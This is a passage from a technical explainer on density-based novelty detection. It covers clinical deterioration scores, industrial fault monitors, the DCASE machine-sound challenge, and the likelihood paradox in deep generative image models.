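|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | | |
| Basic density model | 34 | 16% |
| Weighted kernels, least populated centres removed | 36 | 17% |
| Weighted kernels, most distant centres removed | 46 | 21% |
| One-class SVM | 58 | 27% |
| **Manual** | | |
| Newer score, every 2 hours | 29 | 13% |
| Older score, every 2 hours | 49 | 23% |
| Newer score, every 30 minutes | 54 | 25% |
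| Older score, every 30 minutes | 86 | 40% |

The paper plots detections as curves instead of giving exact counts. Among the automatic methods, the SVM detected the most deteriorating patients and the basic density model the fewest. Within both the automatic and the manual group, methods with more detections also had more false alarms.

Clifton and colleagues call the SVM the superior classifier for identifying deterioration, but its advantage over the density models may just come from a less strict threshold. A fair test would compare detections at the same false-alarm rate. *Identification of Patient Deterioration in Vital-Sign Data using One-Class Support Vector Machines* reports a similar trade-off on artificial data, where the SVM had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 88%, while a Gaussian mixture had 95% and 93%.

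Automatic monitoring compares more favourably with manual scores. The SVM caught more deteriorating patients than the older manual score did with measurements every 30 minutes, and it flagged 58 normal patients, compared with 86 for the older score. The manual scores could match the automatic methods' sensitivity only if nurses took measurements unrealistically often. With measurements every two hours, the older score caught fewer deteriorating patients than the basic density model and raised more false alarms.

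The detection rates are imprecise, however, because only 29 patients deteriorated. If a method caught 20 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Another 230 patients belonged to neither group, so the false-alarm counts don't show how many alarms nurses would have to answer in practice. Between 18% and 25% of the data was also missing for each vital sign except temperature. The skin temperature sensors failed so often that the researchers turned to ear thermometers, whose readings shifted when someone changed a setting.

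### Later comparisons with ordinary scores

Wireless monitors have since made it possible to test Visensia on many more patients. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,529 admissions to two Dutch wards. In 106, the patient needed a rapid response team, emergency surgery or unplanned intensive care, or died. The researchers calculated Visensia's index every minute and compared its warnings with those of the hospital's early warning score, which nurses calculated periodically.

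| | Visensia, every minute | Early warning score, periodic |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a warning beforehand | 58 of 106 (55%) | 54 of 106 (51%) |
| Specificity | 74% | 96% |
| Total warnings | 8,784 | 1,126 |
| Warnings for each event caught | about 150 | 21 |
| Warnings per patient per day | 0.99 | 0.13 |

Visensia detected four more events than the ordinary score but gave over 7,600 more warnings. Its first warning came a median of 8.3 hours before the event, compared with 5.2 hours for the ordinary score, but this difference was not statistically significant. Peelen and colleagues think the study underestimates Visensia's value, because staff were using the ordinary score to make decisions and could also see the continuous measurements. A high ordinary score could lead staff to call the rapid response team, and that call then counted as an event the score had predicted.

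Visensia also did worse in a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. In *Efficacy of Early Warning Scores as the Prediction Tool for Detecting Patients*, Ehara, Masuda and colleagues (2024) studied 356 admissions to a Japanese high-dependency unit, a step between an ordinary ward and intensive care. They tested how well Visensia and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard British score, predicted events such as intubation or unexpected intensive care within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.65 for Visensia and 0.70 for NEWS.

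Visensia's usual alert level of 3.0 also suited these patients poorly, because it flagged only 21% of the readings that preceded an event. Lowering the level to 1.5 raised this to 62%, but also flagged 37% of the other readings. NEWS, at its usual level of 7, flagged 65% of the readings that preceded an event and 28% of the others.

NEWS has an advantage because it includes whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen and whether they are fully conscious. A patient's oxygen saturation may be normal only because of the extra oxygen, and a density model of the vital signs alone can't account for this. However, Visensia's index rose as an event approached, while NEWS was high throughout, so the index may be better at showing when a patient is getting worse. Nurses in this unit recorded vital signs every few hours, so the study didn't test Visensia as a continuous monitor.

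### Density indices and supervised scores in 2025 and 2026

Visensia was still in clinical studies in 2025. Tran and colleagues describe a project at The Ottawa Hospital in which an index of 3.0 or more alerts the rapid response team. Enrolment was complete by April 2025. The researchers mainly test whether the system is practical, for instance whether at least 80% of the data arrives, and ask staff what they think of it. The protocol lets them change the threshold during the study to balance missed deterioration against false alarms.

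Oxford's newer wearable system doesn't use a density index. *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* (Vollam, 2026) describes a display that turns continuous measurements into ordinary early warning points, shown in green, amber or red, with no alarms. In 144 patients with COVID-19, the points were high enough to call for more frequent checks during a third of the monitored time, so an alarm at that level would have been active for almost eight hours a day. The standard across NHS England is NEWS2, a revised version of NEWS, but *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that it too produces many false positives.

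Much of the research has moved to supervised scores, which learn from records of patients who did and did not deteriorate. A density model is attractive when such examples are scarce, but electronic records now provide many. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. eCART, which combines many decision trees learned from past patients, performed best. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand from a simple table, outperformed two other AI scores, including the widely used Epic Deterioration Index. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the Epic index.

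The strongest evidence of benefit comes from CONCERN, a system that learns from how often and when nurses assess a patient and write notes, and doesn't rely mainly on vital signs. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, explains that nurses watch a patient more closely when they notice small changes, and that CONCERN turns this pattern into an hourly risk score for the whole care team. A randomised trial tested the system in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays. None of the BioSign or Visensia trials described above randomly assigned patients or wards to receive alerts.

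A study of the Epic index in 11 New Jersey hospitals, published in July 2026, also found fewer deaths. According to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals began sending the index's alerts to rapid response teams. Like the Pittsburgh study, it compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. The index had predicted deterioration less well than NEWS. If its alerts did save lives, this suggests that an organised response can matter as much as the accuracy of the score.

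## How is the method used to find faults in machines?

Factories were using a version of the method decades before the novelty-detection papers of the 1990s. Engineers record a plant's measurements during a period of normal running, calculate their mean and covariance, and set a limit on how far later readings may stray. The usual measure is Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so a limit on T² is a density threshold for a single Gaussian. The standard limit allows for the fact that the mean μ and covariance matrix C are only estimates from n readings of d measurements:

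limit = F × d(n + 1)(n − 1) / [n(n − d)]

Here F is the value that a variable following the F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. With 50 readings of ten measurements each and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is 26.0. The chi-squared limit, which treats the mean and covariance as exactly known, is 18.3 and would flag about 19% of new normal readings. The two limits converge as n grows. Both assume independent Gaussian readings.

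Plants often have dozens of sensors that rise and fall together, which makes C⁻¹ very sensitive to small errors. A common remedy is principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of measurements that vary most. Engineers compute T² from those combinations alone. They also reconstruct each reading from the combinations and set a second limit on the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the reading and its reconstruction.

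The pump from earlier shows why both limits are necessary. Its temperature and motor current have a correlation of 0.9, so their sum, with each measured in standard deviations, captures 95% of the variation. If the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the current is 1.5 below, the deviations cancel and T² is zero, but the reconstruction error is 4.5, which is 45 times its normal average.

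### Plants with several operating modes

Like any single Gaussian, T² works poorly in a plant that makes several products or runs at several loads, so engineers can use a mixture with one component for each operating mode. They can then set a threshold on the density of the whole mixture. Alternatively, they can calculate, for each mode, the share of its normal readings that would lie closer to its centre than the new reading does, and average these shares, weighted by the responsibilities. The system then raises an alarm if the average exceeds 99%.

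In the two-cluster machine, the point (4, 0) is at a distance of 4 from both centres. Only 0.03% of each mode's readings lie further from its centre, so this rule flags the point. The rule also gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% in each mode, whereas a single density threshold causes more false alarms in the rarer mode.

A real plant also moves between operating modes. A mixture fitted to steady running will flag every start-up and product change. Engineers can add changeovers to the normal data, but the model will then miss a fault that leaves the plant stuck partway through one. They can also suspend the alarm during changeovers, but some faults may be more likely then.

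Researchers often compare these monitors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with several operating modes and a set of built-in faults. They can generate as much normal data and as many examples of each fault as they want. But the detection rates depend on which faults the simulator's designers included, and the false-alarm rates don't account for disturbances the simulator omits, such as maintenance work or a dirty sensor.

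### A classifier with an unknown state

An alarm based on T² indicates that something is unusual but does not identify the fault. Smyth's antenna monitor at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was designed to do both. Its neural network gives a probability q_i(x) for each known state, as if no other state were possible. A Gaussian mixture p(x) fitted to all the familiar data gives P(unknown | x) by the same formula as Bishop's rule, and Smyth divided the remaining probability among the known states:

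P(state i | x) = [1 − P(unknown | x)] × q_i(x)

If the system picks the most probable state in each four-second window, it chooses "unknown" when

z(x) > log[(1 − π) / (πc)] + log q_max(x)

where π is the prior probability of an unknown state, c is its flat density and q_max is the network's highest probability. When the network is certain, the last term is zero and the rule is an ordinary density threshold. When its highest probability is only 0.5, the threshold falls by 0.69. A reading that doesn't clearly match any known state can therefore count as unknown at a slightly lower novelty score.

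The designer still has to choose π and c. Smyth suggested making the unknown state at least as likely as any single known fault. A narrower range of possible values raises c and makes the system more sensitive. The mixture had ten components. It used only two of the network's 12 features because densities are harder to estimate with more features. Smyth chose the two that seemed most sensitive to changes in the antenna, but the mixture can't detect a fault that leaves both unchanged.

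Smyth also used a hidden Markov model, which combines evidence from successive windows by assuming the antenna tends to stay in its current state. If a state lasts D windows on average, the probability of staying in it for another window is 1 − 1/D. Smyth assumed unknown disturbances last ten seconds on average, which gives a probability of 60%, and known faults last an hour, which gives 99.9%.

These assumptions determine how much evidence an alarm needs. Smyth assumed that an unknown disturbance begins about every 20 minutes, or 300 windows. If we ignore the known faults, a single isolated window has to fit the unknown state about 750 times better than the normal state for "unknown" to be the more likely explanation. Two consecutive windows only have to fit it about 35 times better each. A moderate disturbance may therefore trigger an alarm only if it persists.

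In the hour-long trial at Goldstone, Smyth introduced a tachometer fault after 15 minutes and an amplifier fault after 45, each lasting 15 minutes. The network alone gave noisy estimates that could have caused many false alarms. The full system's estimates were much more stable, which Smyth attributed to the hidden Markov model rather than the density model. The hidden Markov model smoothed each estimate using data from five later windows, which delayed it by 20 seconds.

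Smyth expected the laboratory to install such monitors on new antennas in California, Spain and Australia between 1994 and 1996. The monitors would warn operators and record unusual data for later study. Smyth hoped eventually to sort the recordings of unknown states into distinct new faults and add these to the model.

### One model for many engines

Jet engines also produce plenty of normal data. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2008) point out in *Automated novelty detection in industrial systems* that complex high-integrity systems run normally for most of their service lives. Researchers in the same Oxford group have applied novelty detection to jet engine vibration, but healthy engines of the same type vibrate by different amounts, so a model that pools their data can be too loose for most engines and too strict for a few.

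Suppose an engine's vibration varies from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the engines' average levels vary with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled data then have a standard deviation of 3.2, so a 1% false-alarm rate puts the limits 8.1 units on either side of the fleet's average. If a damaged bearing adds 5 units to the vibration of an average engine, the model flags fewer than one flight in 1,000. But it flags 26% of flights by a healthy engine that normally runs 7.5 units above the average. The false-alarm rate across the fleet is 1%, but a few engines cause most of the false alarms.

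A model of the damaged engine's own normal data would have limits only 2.6 units from its average and would flag 99% of the flights with the damaged bearing. But every new engine would need its own normal data.

A compromise is to learn the spread from the whole fleet and only the average level from the individual engine. With an average taken over five flights, the limits are 2.8 units away and the detection rate is still 98%. This fits the situation the Oxford researchers described in their work on support vector machines, where a monitor has to learn what is normal for an engine within a few flights. But if the engine already has a fault during those flights, the monitor will learn the fault as normal.

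### The DCASE machine-sound challenge

The most extensive recent comparison of fault detectors is a yearly competition on machine sounds, which began in 2020 as part of the DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events). Competitors train their detectors only on normal sounds and fix the threshold in advance (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*).

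The 2026 competition tested five kinds of machine, including a sander, a sewing machine and a toy drone. For each, competitors received 1,000 normal clips lasting 6 to 16 seconds. Of these, 990 came from one operating condition and ten from another, which might differ in speed, load or background noise. The same threshold had to work in both conditions. The organisers made the anomalous sounds by deliberately damaging machines, and they played recorded noise from factories and suburban areas through loudspeakers in the laboratory. In 2026 they added a second microphone further from the machine to help competitors separate its sound from the noise.

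The organisers also provide a baseline detector, which DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes in detail. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses 640 numbers describing a short stretch of sound into eight and then tries to reconstruct them. The score is the average squared reconstruction error, much like the second limit in process control. A second version replaces the squared error with a Mahalanobis distance. It computes one distance for each of the two operating conditions, using the covariance of the errors in that condition, and takes the smaller distance as the score.

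The baseline sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) fitted to the scores of the training clips. It should therefore flag 10% of normal clips, but only if the scores follow a gamma distribution and new normal clips score like the training clips.

In practice, the baseline flagged far more than 10%. In the DCASE (2026) results, the squared-error version flagged every toothbrush clip and about 84% of the normal clips from a dust-collecting blower. The Mahalanobis version flagged every clip from four of the five machines. In the DCASE (2025) results, the Mahalanobis version flagged every clip from all eight machines.

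### Scores without usable decisions

The competition ranks detectors using only their anomaly scores, so a bad threshold doesn't affect a team's ranking. The official score is the harmonic mean of the AUROCs for each machine and operating condition and the partial AUROCs for each machine. Guessing gives a score of about 50%. The partial AUROC covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, and the organisers include it because nobody trusts a detector that often raises false alarms.

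| Official score | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 61.6% | 70.2% |
| Second-placed team | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Baseline, squared error | 54.4% | 59.8% |
| Baseline, Mahalanobis distance | 56.5% | 54.8% |

The machines and recordings change every year, so the rise in the winning score doesn't necessarily mean detectors improved by that much. In 2026, the winner's lead over the baselines and the other teams was much larger than in 2025.

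Even the winner of the 2026 competition missed many faults at low false-alarm rates. Its partial AUROC ranged from 57% for the sander to 76% for the blower, but these published values appear to use a standard rescaling that gives 50% for guessing. Without the rescaling, the average detection rate at false-alarm rates between 0 and 10% is about 19% for the sander and 54% for the blower. At the threshold the winning team chose, the detector flagged every anomalous blower clip but also about 65% of the normal ones.

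Several other teams set thresholds that made their detectors' decisions useless. One team placed its threshold at the 90th percentile of the normal training scores, and another aimed to flag 5% of normal training clips. Both detectors flagged every test clip from all five machines, although their scores ranked the clips better than the baseline's did. In 2025, the best entries from nine of the 35 teams also flagged every test clip.

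Both of those 2026 detectors scored a clip by its distance from the most similar training clips. A threshold set from the training clips' own scores will be far too low if each clip counts as its own nearest neighbour, as with a narrow kernel density estimate. Even without this mistake, the threshold may be too low, because a network trained on those clips may place them unusually close together.

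A third team made the opposite error. It used a fixed threshold based on normal training scores, and its published detection rate was 0% for three machines and about 3% for the other two. The published rates combine two operating conditions, and missing every fault in either one gives a rate of zero. These failures don't prove that a fixed threshold can't work. The organisers left the decisions out of the ranking so that teams would not tune thresholds on the test data, which gave the teams little reason to perfect those decisions.

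### Do leading entries still use density or distance?

Distance-based scores are still common among high-ranking entries, but competitors rarely apply them to the raw measurements. They first pass the sound through a large neural network trained on other audio, then compare the resulting features with those of normal clips. The system that ranked 11th of about 170 in 2026 combined seven detectors that used such a network and nearest-neighbour distances. Using these distances is closely related to using a density threshold, because a short distance to the nearest normal clips means that the density around the input is high. The system in 24th place also included Mahalanobis distances.

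One team's entries suggest that the choice of features matters a great deal. Its system that used only Mahalanobis distances and no pretrained network scored 53.4% and came 142nd. When the team added nearest-neighbour distances and features from several pretrained networks, the score rose to 60.3% and the system came 58th. Because the team changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the features and how much from the distances.

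No single approach dominated in 2025 either, and more computation did not reliably give better results. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, report that the winning team adapted a pretrained network by training it to classify the machines' operating conditions. The second-placed team used pretrained networks unchanged, and the third trained small networks from scratch.

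Competitors could test their detectors on a separate set of machines with labelled faults, but high scores there did not indicate high scores on the new machines in the final evaluation. Only 20 of the 35 teams beat both baselines, and only four did so in both operating conditions. Among the top 20 teams, those that did better in the familiar condition tended to do worse in the other one. A detector that works well on fans may therefore work poorly on gearboxes.

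### What happens over months of use?

Test results for machines that run continuously can also look much better than the alarms would be in practice. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* that widely used performance measures are inflated. A well-known example is the rule that counts every reading in a fault as flagged if the detector flags any of them. Suppose each fault lasts 500 readings and faults make up 5% of the data. Under this rule, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random would have a detection rate of 99%, and 84% of the readings counted as flagged would be correct.

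The machine-sound challenge avoids this problem by scoring separate clips, but it has too few clips to measure the false-alarm rates needed in a factory. A monitor that checks one ten-second clip at a time checks 8,640 clips a day. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the highest rate that the partial AUROC covers, it would raise 864 false alarms a day on each healthy machine. Even a detector that flagged none of 100 normal test clips could have a true rate of 3%, or about 250 false alarms a day.

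A longer test on healthy machines would quickly narrow down the false-alarm rate. If false alarms were independent, three days without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one a day. But a three-day test is too short to show how the rate changes as parts wear, seasons change and technicians replace sensors. Measuring that requires records from long deployments, with every alarm checked against the state of the machine, and few such rates have been published.

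## Why do deep generative models rate some novel inputs as more probable than normal ones?

Machine and patient monitors usually score a few dozen measurements at most, whereas a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. By 2018, deep neural networks could learn densities for such pictures and generate realistic new ones. However, networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. The densities were therefore misleading as a test for novelty, although it had seemed that an image classifier could use Bishop's method and decline to answer whenever the density of its input was too low.

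### How a generative model scores an image

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers, and training adjusts f until those numbers roughly follow a standard Gaussian. The log density of the image is log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|. The second part, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches space around x. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN takes the pixels in a fixed order, predicts a distribution for each one from those before it, and multiplies the probabilities of the actual values. A variational autoencoder (VAE) builds an image from a shorter random code, so the image's density is an average over all possible codes. Computing that average exactly is impractical, so researchers use a lower bound instead. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the normal images, or its lower bound for a VAE, much as EM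 does for a mixture.

Papers on images usually report the novelty score in bits per dimension, dividing it by log 2 and by the number of values in the image. A low number means a high density.

### House numbers that look more normal than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, fitted the flow model Glow to CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and then used it to score SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They did the same with FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) as the normal data and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the novel data.

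| Images scored (bits per dimension) | Glow fitted to CIFAR-10 | Glow fitted to FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.39 | 2.90 |
| New images from the same collection | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Novel collection (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 8.69 |
| One flat colour | 0.59 | 0.34 |

House numbers average about one bit per dimension less than new photographs, which makes their average novelty score about 2,290 lower over 3,072 dimensions. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images could not account for the difference.

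Glow also gave house numbers higher densities when the normal data were CelebA (celebrity faces) or ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object). The model fitted to ImageNet also gave CIFAR-10 slightly higher densities than ImageNet. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on the two main pairs. But a model fitted to house numbers gave photographs lower densities than house numbers.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the AUROC for many of these pairs, using Glow and an older flow called RealNVP.

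| Normal data | Novel data | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With an AUROC of 0.06, a threshold that flags 5% of normal photographs can flag at most about 6% of house-number images. Calibrating the threshold on held-out photographs would still give the intended 5% false-alarm rate, so the designer could not detect this failure from normal data alone.

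Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to remove the reversal. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, since the house numbers had the higher density throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models gave nearly identical results. When they split the log density into its two parts, the Gaussian part was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, and the volume term was higher. The volume term therefore seemed to be the cause, but the reversal remained when they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image.

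### Samples far from the peak of the density

In many dimensions, the density can be highest where samples almost never fall. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1, so it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre, called the typical set.

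The log density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. Shrinking a sample by half reduces its squared length from 3,072 to 768, which raises its log density by about 1,150. No normal sample would be that short, because its squared length is 29 standard deviations below the average. But any lower limit on density that accepts the original sample also accepts the shrunken one.

Such samples are rare despite their high density because the region near the centre has so little volume. Halving every coordinate divides a region's volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹, which far outweighs the e¹¹⁵²-fold increase in density.

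In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues make the same argument with the exact centre of the Gaussian. They also show that the reversal doesn't require a deep network. They fitted a single Gaussian, the kind of model that underlies Hotelling's T², to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and used it to score images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.02, even lower than the 0.16 of a deep autoregressive model. When they instead flagged both unusually high and unusually low scores, one of several corrections researchers have tried, the single Gaussian's AUROC rose to 0.76.

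This fits the idea that images of house numbers lie on the high-density side of the typical set, but it does not explain why house numbers in particular lie there.

### Novel data with less variety

One way to end up there is to have the same average as the normal data but less spread. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN fits this description: its average pixel values are close to those of CIFAR-10, and its variance is between 11% and 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For the version of Glow with a constant volume term, they approximated the average log density with a second-order expansion around the shared mean:

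average for SVHN − average for CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance for red, green and blue, summed over the pixels. The values a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Since the weights appear only as squares, the approximation predicts a reversal whatever the network has learned, which would explain why longer training and averaging didn't help. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers.

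A small difference in spread can have a large effect because it adds up over the dimensions. Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the novel data have the same mean but 10% less variance in every dimension. With one dimension, the AUROC is 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It falls to 0.44 with ten dimensions, 0.30 with 100, and 0.002 with 3,072.

Entropy extends this idea beyond Gaussians. The entropy H of a distribution is the average novelty score of its samples under their own true density, so it is low for data with little variety. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an earlier formula for the difference in average log density between normal data from P and novel data from Q:

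average for P − average for Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly the model p fits each distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. If the model fits the normal data perfectly, the difference is negative whenever the entropy of the normal data exceeds that of the novel data by more than KL(Q‖P). Novel data can therefore be quite unlike the normal data and still score as more normal on average.

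Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, which changes each pixel by only a few grey levels out of 255. The AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1, with either CIFAR-10 or CelebA as the normal data. The noise raises the entropy of the house numbers but also makes them fit the model worse, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

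It does show that the variance of individual pixels is too crude an explanation, because this much noise adds well under 1% to that variance. The noise instead destroys smoothness, because neighbouring pixels in a clean house number are often almost identical and the noise makes them differ.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues explain why smoothness matters so much to a flow. Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for the others:

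new value = (old value + t) × eˢ

The volume term is the sum of all the scales, so training favors large values of s. But a large s also magnifies what remains after the shift, which lowers the Gaussian part of the likelihood. A large s raises the overall likelihood only if −t is an accurate prediction of the old value. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when some of its pixels are easy to predict from the rest.

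Each time the prediction error halves, s can grow by log 2, which adds one bit to the log-likelihood for every value the layer changes. The one-bit difference between photographs and house numbers is roughly what we would expect if the network predicted the pixels of house numbers with half the error it made on photographs.

In the usual design, the fixed and changing pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel that the layer changes has unchanged neighbours. The network can predict a changing pixel mostly from these neighbours, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. This is true of clothes, digits, faces and house numbers. The layers of a small RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, although the network had never processed a digit before.

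The researchers then made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so neighbouring pixels were of little use. The first layer predicted badly, as expected, but the second and third produced almost perfect reconstructions, even for images of digits. Training only on clothing can't teach a network to predict the top of a digit from the bottom. Instead, the layers had learned a general way to copy images, in which the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer decoded it.

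If this account is correct, making copying harder should reduce the reversal. Kirichenko and colleagues forced the prediction networks to pass their information through a narrow layer of 100, 50 or 10 numbers. With clothing as the normal data, the likelihood of digits fell below that of clothing, and the narrower layers separated the two better. With faces as the normal data, the same change helped, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

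A lack of capacity does not explain the high likelihoods either, because a flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN's house numbers separated the two clearly. However, that flow still gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, so the separation did not extend to other novel images.

Another test replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. A flow fitted to the CIFAR-10 features detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.73, and the AUROC was above 0.99 for the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. Since 1,792 is still a large number of dimensions, high dimensionality alone does not cause the reversal, and what the dimensions represent also matters.

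The details about coupling layers apply only to flows that use them, but VAEs, autoregressive models and even a single Gaussian show the same reversal. A broader explanation is that any model that learns how similar neighbouring pixels usually are will give a high density to images in which they are even more similar. This also explains why the flat grey image had the highest density of all.

### Is the model wrong or the method?

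The accounts above leave open whether the true density of CIFAR-10 is also higher for house numbers. If it is, a better model would not help. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that it isn't and that the models estimate it wrongly. They reason that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the process that produced CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples, so the true density of a house number would be zero and a perfect model would flag every one.

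They use a small example to show how a model can make this error and still look excellent. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible novel ones. A model gives 99% of the probability to the normal images and 1% to the novel ones, spread evenly within each group. Each novel image then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 for each normal image. Yet the model generates a normal image 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on normal data is only 0.01 below the best possible value. If there are only 100 novel images, giving them 0.01% of the probability is enough to cause the error. Smooth images may well be such a small group, because pixels can form far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

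This would explain why models can have good held-out likelihoods and generate realistic photographs, never house numbers, but still fail to detect novel inputs. It also fits the result for the single Gaussian, which is not the true density of photographs.

Zhang and colleagues object that the typical-set account requires that the process behind CIFAR-10 can produce images of house numbers, though extremely rarely. No detector could then separate the two collections perfectly. They also object that a wrong model could detect novel inputs better than the right one, and they built an example. They treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, drew 40,000 samples from it and fitted a second, less accurate model to them. With celebrity faces as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.96 for the true density and 0.98 for the second model.

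They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses contains sequences with about 75 heads but leaves out the sequence of 100 heads. Yet 100 heads is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75. If we replace one of those sequences with 100 heads, the new set is the same size and has a slightly higher total probability. People usually trust the typical set because it is small and contains nearly every sample, but the new set has both properties too.

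This objection is correct, but most people would still be suspicious of 100 heads in a row because they can think of another process, such as a two-headed coin, that would produce that result. Their suspicion depends on an assumption about novel inputs, not on the normal data alone.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any score computed from a single input, some novel distributions can't be distinguished from the normal one, even if the true density is known. In one example, the normal data come from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and they create novel data by moving each sample onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The moved samples form a line instead of a round cloud, but each keeps the same density under the Gaussian. The densities of the novel and normal data therefore have the same distribution, and the AUROC is 0.5.

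Their own account also assumes that the normal process could never produce the novel images, which they acknowledge nobody can test. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* questions this assumption because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the pictures would make every image possible under both processes. For practical purposes, though, the explanations are largely compatible. Smoothness and low entropy describe which novel images get high densities, coupling layers show how one type of network assigns those densities, and the typical set explains why the model never generates such images itself.

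### Why a perfect density would not be enough

If the normal process can occasionally produce the same values as a fault, even the true density doesn't determine which inputs are unusual, because the ranking by density depends on the scale used to measure them. Taking logarithms reversed the ranking of two vibration readings, and Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can give all inputs the same density or rank them in any other order.

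Suppose normal readings x follow the exponential distribution, with density e^(−x) for x above zero. The novelty score is simply x, and a threshold of 4.6 flags the largest 1% of readings. Now record the same readings as u = 1 − e^(−x). This loses no information, because x = −log(1 − u). When the scale changes, the density must be divided by the rate at which u changes with x, which is also e^(−x):

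density of u = e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1

Every value of u between 0 and 1 has the same density, so every reading has a novelty score of zero. Even a reading of 10, which only one normal reading in 22,000 exceeds, becomes u = 0.99995 and gets the same score as any other. If we instead record v = (1 − e^(−2x))/2, the density becomes eˣ, so the largest readings have the highest densities and a density threshold would flag the smallest readings first.

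The same construction works in any number of dimensions. In two or more, one can even swap the densities of a normal and a novel input without changing the overall distribution. Converting the data to a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, therefore doesn't prevent the problem. A two-sided test also fails on the flat scale, because no density there is unusually low or high.

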